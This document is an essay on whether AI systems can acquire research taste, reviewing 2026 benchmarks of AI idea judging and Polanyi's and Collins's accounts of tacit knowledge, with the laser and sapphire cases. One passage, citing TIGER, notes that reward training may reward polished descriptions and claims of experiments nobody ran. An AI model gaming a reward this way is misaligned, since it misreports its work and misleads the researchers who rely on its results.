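# Can research taste be passed on to AI systems the way advisors pass it to students?

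## What research taste is and what it would mean to pass it on

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions before the outcome is known. Scientists talk about it most often in connection with supervision. Suppose a doctoral student brings her advisor three project ideas. Within a minute he crosses out two and tells her to start on the third. When she asks what is wrong with the others, he says that one feels like a dead end, and that the other would probably work but nobody would use the answer. He can't explain any further, but he would make the same choice again tomorrow. She takes his advice because enough of his past choices have turned out well.

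An advisor's research taste is tacit knowledge, which he uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Michael Rowe, who writes on health professions education, defines taste in his note *Research taste* as the capacity to recognise what matters before one can fully say why. He contrasts it with technical skill, which makes a researcher better at things she has already decided to do, while taste shapes the decision.

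Taste is slow to learn because feedback is scarce. Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing a research idea often takes months. A researcher therefore learns only a few times a year whether a choice was any good. Olah's first exercise is a more structured version of the meeting above. The student lists her ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones where they disagree. The ratings give her a quick proxy for the feedback she would otherwise get from months of work.

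AI agents can now search the literature, write the code, run the experiments and draft the report, but they have taken over less of the choice of what to work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI laboratories, which found no sign that any of the four depended on its agents to set the research agenda or decide budgets. Whether agents could also choose what to work on depends on where they would get the judgment that an advisor brings to that choice.

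### Competing definitions

People who study taste in AI systems agree that it concerns choices made before the evidence is available, but they disagree about which choices it includes and what makes a choice right.

For Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, taste is the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and citations measure the impact. Write $c_t(p)$ for the citations that a paper $p$ gains in its $t$-th year, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an expected value. The paper's potential impact is then the expected total over all years:

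$$I(p) = \mathbb{E}[c_1(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_2(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_3(p)] + \cdots$$

A model judges well if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the larger $I$. It proposes well if its own ideas have a high expected $I$. The formula draws on Hume's argument in aesthetics that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Tong and colleagues treat citations as a verdict of that kind. By this definition, an advisor who disagrees with his field has poor taste until the field comes to agree with him. The formula's infinite sum allows for late recognition in principle, but the citation counts available for training do not, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that taste may be broader than their definition and might include a sense of whether an experimental design is feasible.

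In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They judge it by the results of running the experiments rather than by anyone's opinion of them. They fix the problem in advance, so they measure only design and interpretation. Their score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing an expert's experiments need to reach a result divided by the computing the tested researcher's experiments need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours on a GPU and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

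A third definition, from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Zhong and colleagues give models a research area's literature up to the end of 2025, have them write proposals from it, and compare these with the papers the same community published in 2026. This comparison judges the proposals against what researchers chose to do, which may not be what they should have done. Zhong and colleagues therefore also ask experts to review proposals that no human paper matched, in case some are missed opportunities.

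Whether a model's disagreement with researchers counts as poor taste depends on the standard used to judge taste. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps. The paper's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Depending on the model, the models consistently chose against the authors in 15.0% to 36.2% of 80 such pairs. Trehan and Chopra call this "stable divergence" because a paper's authors are not the final word on what should follow it. If taste is defined by what researchers choose, the same figures are error rates, and a larger sample would not settle which term is right.

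Taste can also mean one researcher's preferences among research ideas, which *TIGER* (2026) aims to learn from a fixed set of that researcher's judgments. This comes closest to what a student learns from an advisor, but the advisor may be wrong.

### Four abilities

The word "taste" covers several abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) separates strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, choosing how to approach it. Dividing taste into four abilities is more useful here because the experiments on AI systems are divided the same way.

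Judging a proposal means deciding whether a plan that someone has already written deserves to go ahead, as the advisor with the three ideas did. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only one part of this skill, spotting a plan that cannot work. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from submissions to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked twelve models whether each experimental design could test its hypothesis, regardless of novelty or importance. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals whose soundness the conference's reviewers had rated low. Telling the models to be strict cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut their approval of sound proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%. The stricter prompt mostly made the models more likely to reject any proposal, not better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. The reviewers had seen full papers with results,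 so their ratings are an imperfect standard for judging the plans alone. But when Ho and colleagues had researchers judge 327 of the plans without results, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers found unsound.

Choosing a problem is harder to test because the researcher has to come up with the options instead of judging a given list. Olah uses "taste" only in this sense, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Feedback is also slowest for this ability, because a poor choice may look fine until the project ends.

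Designing an experiment means finding the test from which the researcher will learn the most for the resources it takes. Kanke says that for a first test that takes few resources to be useful, its outcome must not be obvious in advance, and the researcher's expectation about it must be accurate enough to act on.

Reading a result means deciding what it supports. If a new method scores one point higher than the old one, for example, the gain may only reflect variation between runs. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then discarded any single-run gain smaller than that variation.

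In practice, a system can be good at one of these abilities and not at another. Kanke had six models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose five small experiments at a time, forecast the outcomes and rank the proposals. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments. Model judges found a respectable 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but there was no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written down first. Seven papers is a small sample, and the judges were themselves AI models. Still, the result suggests that doing well at one of the four abilities isn't enough to credit a system with taste in general.

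### What transmission requires

Transmission means that a particular teacher changed the learner's judgment, and that the change carries over to cases the teacher never discussed. This is a stronger claim than saying the learner is competent. If the student picks her projects well five years after the meeting, that alone doesn't show she learned to do so from her advisor.

For an advisor to have passed on taste, he must have caused the student's good judgment. Promising students look for strong advisors, and strong advisors pick promising students, so her record could be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who entered the laboratory rather than what they learned there. Her judgment must also extend to new cases, because memory alone would let her repeat his verdicts on ideas they had discussed. The equivalent for a model is a test on held-out cases, which its developers kept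 out of training so that it cannot succeed by recall.

To acquire her advisor's taste, a student must pick up more than his topics. If she works on protein folding because he does, she will agree with him about many proposals even if she hasn't learned how he tells a good one from a bad one. Olah warns that a researcher's taste is probably heavily influenced by their collaborators and advisor, and suggests asking where that circle has been wrong in recent years. Rowe wants supervision to develop independent judgment rather than deference to whatever the field currently cares about.

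Finally, her choices must be good, because an advisor can pass on a prejudice as effectively as an insight. In one of the replies Olah collected, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to reply.

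A model could meet the last of these requirements and fail the one about cause. Suppose a system proposes changes to a training procedure and gets a score for each within the hour, while its developers keep adjusting it toward the proposals that raised the score. After enough rounds, it picks good experiments. People chose the problem and the score, which took some taste, but nobody taught the system which experiment to run, so it has acquired part of research taste without receiving it from anyone. Something like this may already be happening. The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested beat their human experts, and they suggest that such gains may be a by-product of general capability. The word "teacher" can also mislead. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reasoning of a "teacher" and found that it made better decisions on new tasks, but the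 teacher was another model that had access to the outcome of each choice, and the lesson came from those outcomes.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, developers run it on an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters slightly whenever its predictions are wrong. That text includes published papers, but much less of it consists of supervision traces (the comments on drafts, meeting notes, rejected plans and revisions that advising produces), because most of these are in private files.

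Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. An advisor's collected comments on student drafts could serve as these examples. A simpler method is to put examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model with a request. Including twenty of the advisor's past verdicts may bring the model's next answer closer to the advisor's, but the model's parameters don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) found prompt examples less effective on held-out choices by individual researchers than a method that explicitly learned the structure of each person's preferences from the same few judgments.

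An advisor who cannot explain his verdicts can still give them, and developers can collect them as preference data. Each record shows which of two or more items a judge preferred, with or without a reason. Developers can train a reward model on many such records to predict the judge's verdict on items the judge has never seen. In reinforcement learning, another model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model that produced them toward outputs that score higher.

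Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same field and year, marked the one with clearly more citations as preferred, and trained a model to predict the preferred paper from titles and abstracts. A second model then wrote several follow-up ideas for a given paper. The first model compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

The main weakness is that the reward model only approximates the judge. A checker can often establish that an answer in mathematics or programming is correct, but no such check exists for a research idea. Training can therefore raise the predicted score without producing ideas the judge would consider better. *TIGER* lists what might earn an undeserved reward: polished descriptions, repackaged literature, and claims of experiments that nobody ran.

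### How to read the scores

Most tests of taste present two items and report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's choice matches the reference answer. Guessing gives 50%. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the preference was strong. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is not clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the reference answers on only 77% of pairs. This inter-rater agreement, how often independent judges give the same verdict, sets a practical ceiling on scores when human opinion is the answer key.

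The chance level depends on the scoring rule. Many models tend to pick the first item, or the second, because of its position, so careful researchers ask each question twice with the order reversed and give credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, and always picking the first item scores zero. One small model that Tong and colleagues tested before training scored 5.3%, most likely because it was choosing by position.

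Similar scores can therefore mean different things. Pan and colleagues showed models a point in a long task where two directions were open, one of which had later turned out better. The best model scored 59.7% under the stricter rule, where chance is 25%. The score on the safety proposals was 60%, but chance there is 50%. Suppose, crudely, that each answer is either reliably right or a random guess. Then about 46% of the answers were reliably right in Pan and colleagues' test, and only 20% were on the safety proposals.

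### Four views

There are four competing views on whether an AI system could acquire research taste, and from whom. The first is that taste can be passed on only through shared practice, because an advisor's knowledge shows in how he works and is never fully written down. The second is that a field's written record is enough, since papers, citations and publication decisions already record the judgments of thousands of qualified people. The third is that a system needs no teacher, because it can learn which experiments were worth running by running enough of them and seeing the results. The fourth, sceptical view is that there is little to pass on, because experts disagree so often about which ideas are good that a system trained on their judgments would learn mostly noise and personal preference.

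## The view that taste passes only through shared practice

The argument that taste passes only through shared practice comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, and Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists work. If they are right, an AI system trained on text has missed the taste a student gets from working with an advisor.

### Polanyi's argument

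Polanyi made the argument at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The later book starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how she does it, and even while believing a false explanation.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why experts can't simply look inward and report what they know. He distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it. Someone reading a friend's mood attends to the mood but relies on small facial movements that she could not list. If she concentrates on the movements, she can no longer read the mood. Polanyi granted that studying the parts of a skill can help in training, but the learner must then work out for herself how to put them back together.

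He thought scientific judgment had the same structure. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but this knowledge is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, an advisor who rejects a project idea within a minute would be attending to whether the project will lead anywhere, while relying on many details of the plan, few of which he could name afterwards.

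Polanyi argued that a teacher can only point at instances and leave the pupil to work out what they have in common. This was his reply to the objection that people must be able to convey skills, since they teach them. For example, if an advisor calls three proposals dead ends, the student has to find the feature that made him say so. If she finds it, she has discovered something he was unable to tell her.

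Polanyi concluded that an art nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice". The philosopher Yu quotes this line in *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective* to explain why research traditions stay local. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi added that the apprentice picks up rules the master doesn't know. She can do this only by trusting and imitating him before she can judge whether he is right.

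He applied this directly to research taste. In a passage Yu quotes, he says that students in a great laboratory see, among other things, how the master chooses problems, reacts to unforeseen difficulties, and keeps speculating about "a hundred possibilities which are never to materialize". Yu also points to the many Nobel laureates who trained under other laureates, although ambitious students seek out such people.

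Another reason Polanyi thought the choice of a problem is tacit comes from an old puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. Polanyi answered that a researcher already has a tacit sense of the solution. In the passage of *The Tacit Dimension* quoted in *more Meno*, he calls a problem good if this sense of something hidden is true, and original if nobody else can see the possibilities it suggests.

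Bradie, in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, objects that the paradox can be resolved without appeal to tacit knowing. That seems right for well-defined problems. Someone looking for the prime factors of a large number knows exactly what would count as an answer and has no inkling of what it is. But this doesn't explain why an advisor expects one open question to be worth two years of work and another not to be. Polanyi describes that expectation well, but does less to show that a person can acquire it only from a master.

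### The laser builders

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for evidence in laboratories where physicists were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. They had to send an even electrical discharge through the gas without setting off an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a working version in early 1970. The device fitted on a bench and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler model could build another in a few days. It also suited a study of learning because no one could dispute whether a laser worked.

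In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve links through which the skill passed, someone went to work at another laboratory for a time. Attempts often failed even after a visit, and more visits followed. Only people who had built a working laser managed to pass on the skill. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built one.

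Contact mattered partly because the experts didn't know which details were important. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory needed his earlier experience to see that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then considered insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a second British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

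These results are weaker evidence against learning from text than they first appear, because much of the text was deliberately uninformative. The early articles were mostly claims to priority. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. If an author leaves out a detail to keep an advantage, the reader's failure doesn't show that the detail could not be conveyed in writing. Collins also describes a later article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins wrote before the outcome was known.

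### The sapphire measurements

Collins's second case comes closer to taste, because some of what passed between the laboratories was judgment about evidence. A struck crystal rings, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. For about twenty years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian figure.

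Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts how a group in Glasgow finally matched it. In the summer of 1998, members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group went on alone for three weeks, trying twenty ways of suspending a crystal that Chekhov had left behind, and reached only 2 × 10⁷. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back with another one, and in June 1999, after a further week of work, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

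Some of what they learned was craft. The crystal hung in a loop of thread, which needed a little grease to prevent friction. The Russians had published this and had even suggested pork fat, but they could not put into words how much to use. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose.

The Glasgow physicists thought the most important thing they had learned was patience. They had usually stopped when several runs gave the same Q and taken that as the answer. Chekhov would make tiny changes to the set-up for days before he believed such a figure. Almost every fault in the apparatus drains energy from the crystal and makes the reading too low, so a steady low reading may mean only that the same fault is still there. Watching Chekhov work changed how the group read a result. Their decision to persist through months of failure was also a choice about which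 problem deserved their time, and they made it because they had seen how carefully he worked and trusted him.

By September 1999, a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present. This nearly meets the definition of transmission, because the change had an identifiable teacher and carried over to a new crystal in a different laboratory.

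The Glasgow case doesn't show that personal contact was the only way to learn the measurement. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins himself suggested that experimenters could publish how hard a measurement had been, for example that it took 17 months and about 165 runs the first time and now usually takes seven runs. Readers would then know not to give up or settle for a low figure after a morning's work. The Glasgow group could therefore have learned some of the patience it learned from Chekhov by reading a paragraph in a journal article.

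### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people should distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge, according to the description of his book at Chicago Reference, is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. They may have kept it secret, or never realised anyone needed to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work, and scientists could in principle work out the mechanism. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the sense of what one can properly say in a language, belongs to a society, and nobody knows how to make it explicit.

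Most of what the laser builders and the Glasgow group lacked was relational knowledge by this standard. In the sapphire paper, which uses an earlier classification, Collins says that the Moscow and Glasgow groups already shared the broad language of science, so the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, the kind behind speaking one's native language, apparently did not pass between them. This weakens the argument a good deal, because the two best-known cases in which scientists needed personal contact largely involve knowledge that somebody could have written down.

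Research taste includes all three kinds of knowledge. An advisor may reject a project because he knows that another group tried it and quietly gave up. That knowledge is relational, and he could state it in a sentence. His quick recognition of a bad plan, built up over hundreds of projects, is closer to somatic knowledge because it depends on what his brain has learned to pick out, although it involves no muscles. It does not obviously require a human brain. The collective part is his sense of which questions matter to the field now, which old problems no longer interest it, and how surprising a claim must be before colleagues will want another control experiment. The view that taste needs shared practice depends most on this part.

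Collins holds that people get collective tacit knowledge only by living in the community that has it. He separates actions that people perform the same way every time from actions whose right form depends on the situation and on local custom. A machine can copy the first kind. To get the second kind right in a new situation, it would have to keep up with customs as they change, and Collins argued in 1990 that computers cannot do this because nobody can bring them up as members of a society. By the same reasoning, a scientist who returns to a field after ten years away has a badly outdated sense of what is interesting, even though she still remembers the literature.

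Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that any knowledge is collective. The laser builders had to talk to people who had built lasers, but it doesn't follow that the community had a skill beyond what each builder had learned. If Turner is right, a learner needs enough of the right interactions but doesn't need to be a member of the community, which is a much easier condition for an AI system to meet.

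### Fluency through talk alone

Collins made a further concession, which matters even more for AI, when he and Robert Evans introduced the idea of interactional expertise in 2002. This is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it. A sociologist who spends years talking with physicists may learn to discuss their experiments as they do without being able to run one. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

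Science already relies on the judgment of people who can fluently discuss work they have never done. Reviewers of grant applications often judge proposals from specialties close to their own in which they have never worked, and managers of large projects choose between technical plans they could not carry out. Judging a proposal mostly involves reading and arguing. If a person can learn to do this through talk alone, that part of taste doesn't require shared practice in the laboratory, and it is harder to argue that a system trained on language can't acquire it.

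Collins maintained, however, that interactional expertise is itself tacit, and that a person gets it from conversation with experts and not from books alone. But conversations can be transcribed, and reading a million transcripts is closer to taking part in a discussion than reading about a bicycle is to riding one. Experiments are needed to find out how much is lost by reading discussions instead of taking part in them.

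An interactional expert must make the judgments a practitioner would make, not just sound like one. The models that Ho and colleagues tested on conference proposals approved most of the plans that reviewers had rated low on soundness. Reading about experiments had not yet given those models interactional expertise in experimental design.

### How unspoken knowledge could pass at all

Polanyi's account doesn't explain how an apprentice learns if the master can't say what he is doing and she can't tell which of his actions matter. Miton and DeDeo (2022) propose a mechanism and simulate it in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*.

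They describe a practice as a list of facets, each a choice about what to do in a certain situation. In horse riding, one facet might be whether to raise or lower the hands when the horse does a particular thing, and another whether to straighten or relax the back. Constraints link the facets. Some pairs of choices go well together, and others make the rider work harder, so she can feel that something is off without knowing what. The teacher fixes a few facets and leaves the rest alone, for example by shouting "back straight!" or tying a beginner's wrist to a fishing rod.

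Miton and DeDeo illustrate this with six facets, each set to 0 or 1. The practice to be learned is 111000. Four of the constraints are enough to follow the example. Facets 1 and 2 work best when they match, as do 4 and 5. Facets 2 and 6 work best when they differ, as do 3 and 4. The teacher fixes only facets 3 and 6.

| Facet | Setting | Why the learner ends up there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The teacher fixes it |
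| 6 | 0 | The teacher fixes it |
| 4 | 0 | It should differ from facet 3 |
| 5 | 0 | It should match facet 4 |
| 2 | 1 | It should differ from facet 6 |
| 1 | 1 | It should match facet 2 |

The settings for facets 1 to 6 are 111000, so two instructions have produced all six choices. A real learner would make small adjustments until the practice stopped feeling awkward, rather than reason through the table. The practice never becomes perfectly comfortable, because the full network has more constraints and some of them conflict. For example, no setting of facets 2, 5 and 6 satisfies all three links among them.

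The general version gives the probability that a learner settles on any particular pattern. Write $\sigma_i$ for her choice on facet $i$, with $+1$ and $-1$ in place of 1 and 0:

$$P(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\beta \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + \tau \sum_{i \in T} t_i\,\sigma_i\right)$$

The first sum measures how well the choices fit together. The number $r_{ij}$ is positive if facets $i$ and $j$ should match and negative if they should differ, so every satisfied constraint raises the sum and every broken one lowers it. The second sum measures how well the learner's choices match the teacher's on $T$, the set of facets where the teacher intervenes, and $t_i$ is the choice the teacher wants on facet $i$. The constant $\beta$ sets how sensitive the learner is to the constraints, $\tau$ sets how strongly she follows the teacher, and $Z$ makes the probabilities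 add up to one.

The constraints hold a practice in place by making departures from it less likely. If a learner at 111000 switches facet 4 by mistake, this breaks its constraints with facets 3 and 5. If each constraint has strength 1 and counts once in the sum, and $\beta$ is 1, the exponent falls by 4. The mistaken pattern is $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than the correct one, so the learner will tend to drift back.

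The formula also shows what the teacher adds. If the learner reverses all her choices, each product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ stays the same, so the first sum doesn't change. She therefore can't use feedback from the world to choose between 111000 and 000111, which work equally well. Only the teacher's part of the formula favours the one her community uses.

In a larger simulation by Miton and DeDeo, the teacher fixed four of thirty facets, and about 70% of learners reproduced the whole practice exactly. When learners instead copied each facet separately, with the same average number of mistakes, fewer than 1% got all thirty right. Miton and DeDeo also found that, across networks of 10 to 100 facets, fixing 10% to 15% of the facets was enough for at least half of the learners to match the teacher perfectly.

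A learner who fails is as likely to differ from the teacher on twenty facets as on three, because her mistakes support one another and settle into a different practice. Miton and DeDeo therefore predict that tacit teaching will produce many near-perfect students, a few very poor ones and hardly anyone in between, even among students of equal ability. Further instruction may not help the very poor students, because they would have to change many habits at once. Their only remedy is to start again as beginners, which is hard for a person, but the developers of an AI model can go back to an earlier saved version.

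The community matters in this model too. If each student taught only one other, a practice with a 70% chance of being passed on correctly each time would have about a 3% chance of surviving ten handovers intact. When a class of learners compares results and teaches the majority version, the practice can last for many generations, because learners who make mistakes usually make different ones.

These results all come from simulation. They show that unspoken knowledge could pass this way, but they do not establish whether advisors pass on taste this way. Two of the simulation's assumptions fit research poorly. The learner needs prompt feedback from the constraints, which a rider gets in seconds and a researcher choosing problems may not get for months. If $\beta$ is zero, so that the learner feels no feedback, four interventions fix four facets and she guesses the other 26, getting about 17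 of 30 right. The teacher also has to know which few facets to fix. In the simulation, the teacher finds them by trying each option and keeping the one that brings the learner closest to the target, but few advisors have enough students for that.

However, the formula doesn't require the learner to be human. Miton and DeDeo note that the same mathematics describes the Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural network. A model that had already learned from text how the parts of a good project fit together might need only a few well-chosen corrections from an advisor. This theory of apprenticeship therefore gives some reason to think a machine could learn as an apprentice.

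### What language models learned without a master

The economist David Autor called the problem that tacit knowledge posed for automation "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers once had to write out every rule a computer followed, so they could not automate tasks that people perform without knowing the rules. Neural networks avoid the problem by learning from examples. Collins partly anticipated this in a chapter from about 2000. According to the reading notes *what is tacit knowledge?* (2021), he argued against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that such networks can absorb a practice, though not everything about it.

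Yet in the sapphire paper of the same year, Collins gave the ability to form acceptable phrases in one's native language as his example of the deepest tacit knowledge. He wrote that such abilities are passed on "only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Language models have since acquired this ability from text, without a master to correct their first attempts. They write grammatical sentences and can switch between the styles of a legal contract and a bedtime story, although linguists have never written down all the rules for either. So a learner can pick up from text something nobody can state, as long as the text contains enough examples of people doing it.

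Polanyi argues that a skill nobody can state is passed on by example, and therefore by personal contact. Language models are good evidence for the first step, since they learned from examples. The second step fails, at least for grammar and style, which the models learned without personal contact.

Whether AI systems can learn research taste without shared practice depends on where examples of it can be found. Every printed sentence is an example of grammar, but a published paper shows only one choice of problem and usually omits the options its authors turned down. Some researchers argue that publication records still contain a field's collective tacit knowledge.

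Defenders of shared practice can give up the claim about grammar and still insist that a learner needs feedback, both from the world and from other people. The Glasgow physicists had read about the pork fat, but they needed the crystal's ringing to find out whether they had used the right amount, and Chekhov to tell them that a steady reading could still be wrong. A model that has only read about experiments can predict what researchers tend to do next, but no result has ever contradicted its own choices. This is a fair point about pretraining, but it applies less to AI agents that run experiments, because they get feedback from the world without a master.

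The need for feedback from other people is harder to dismiss. Grammar changes slowly enough that a model can rely for years on what it learned from old text, but a field's sense of what is worth doing can change within months, sometimes because of a single result. A learner therefore has to keep finding out what colleagues think of its latest ideas. Researchers can criticise a model's proposals just as they can a student's, and the model's developers can train it on the criticism. If this counts as taking part in a community, then an AI system may need shared practice, but Collins's argument no longer gives a reason to think it can't have it.

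Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by giving one model replies to its own proposals and a second model the same number of replies, from the same people, to someone else's proposals. If the first model chose better on held-out cases, it would have learned something from taking part that the second did not learn from reading.

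## The view that taste can be learned from the record a field leaves

Editors exercise research taste when they accept one paper and reject another, as do researchers when they cite one study and ignore a similar one. Journals and citation databases preserve millions of these choices. On this view, a learner doesn't need an advisor because it can learn a field's standards by training on the field's past choices.

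Any single choice is unreliable, since reviewers often disagree about the same paper, but mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices. If 101 independent judges each pick the better of two papers 60% of the time, their majority picks it about 98% of the time. This works only if the judges err independently. If most of a field overrates fashionable topics, adding more of its choices makes that preference clearer, and a model trained on them will learn it too.

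### From journal articles to tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the view in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. Institutional traces are the record of what a field published, where, and at what level of prestige. They argue that this record holds what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge in a form that a model can learn.

They began by turning articles from eight social sciences into short pitches. A language model read each article and wrote a paragraph of 120 to 150 words on the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. They told it to leave out the results, the authors and the journal, not to improve a weak idea, and to present the idea "the way a doctoral student would pitch their idea to an advisor". One pitch, for example, is about how employers react when a job applicant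 lists video gaming on a résumé instead of volleyball.

Next, Gong and colleagues sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, experts on the team placed 19 journals. In the other seven fields, specialists nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation statistics, surveys of researchers and the rankings that tenure committees use. The top tier in economics contains five journals, including *Econometrica*, and the bottom tier includes *Agricultural Economics* and the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. Each pitch received the tier of the journal that published the article.

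Finally, they fine-tuned models to read a pitch and answer with one word, the name of its tier. They trained on one field at a time, using between 2,094 and 5,593 examples, and fine-tuning the smallest OpenAI model cost about $10 per field. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025 that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. Management had 120 test pitches and each of the other fields had 200, divided equally among the tiers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

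| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning improved every model in every field, by an average of 35 percentage points. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate when they were more confident, naming the right tier an average of 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest.

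The record goes out of date slowly. When Gong and colleagues trained a management model on articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, which they attribute to rising standards at the top journals. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the gap. Collins would expect a learner cut off from the field to fall behind it, and this model did, but it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

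### The comparison with experts

In management, Gong and colleagues also had 48 journal editors and editorial board members rate eight pitches each. On average, an expert's rating matched the journal's tier 36.2% of the time, and the experts' majority vote matched it 41.6% of the time. Eleven frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available in March 2026, averaged 31.1%. The best fine-tuned model, which had only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%.

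The expert vote is a weak benchmark because it rested on about three ratings per pitch. Gong and colleagues left out the 31 of 120 pitches on which the experts tied. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, however. A second panel of 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and its majority reached 40.8%. Panels drawn from this group that were as small as the expert ones averaged 36.1%, so the extra votes added about five points. If extra votes had helped the experts as much, the experts would have reached about 46%. Leaving out the ties didn't put the experts at a disadvantage either. On the remaining 89 pitches, two fine-tuned models working together scored 62.9%.

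The question put to the experts matters more than the number who voted. They rated the quality of each idea, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 4,479 examples of which ideas appeared in which tier of journal. An editor who correctly rates an idea as dull is still marked wrong if a top journal published it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that publication also depends on execution, writing and luck, but reply that this noise affects every evaluator equally. That is true of luck, but if top journals systematically prefer certain topics or theories, the trained model can learn that preference and become more accurate, while an expert who judges only quality loses accuracy by ignoring it.

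The frontier models had a similar handicap. Nobody had shown them where management draws the line between a strong idea and a fair one, and six of the eleven never rated any pitch "limited". They did much better when comparing two pitches. GPT-5.2 named the right tier for only 31.0% of pitches, but it picked the pitch from the higher tier in 78.7% of 300 pairs, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on these pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% after.

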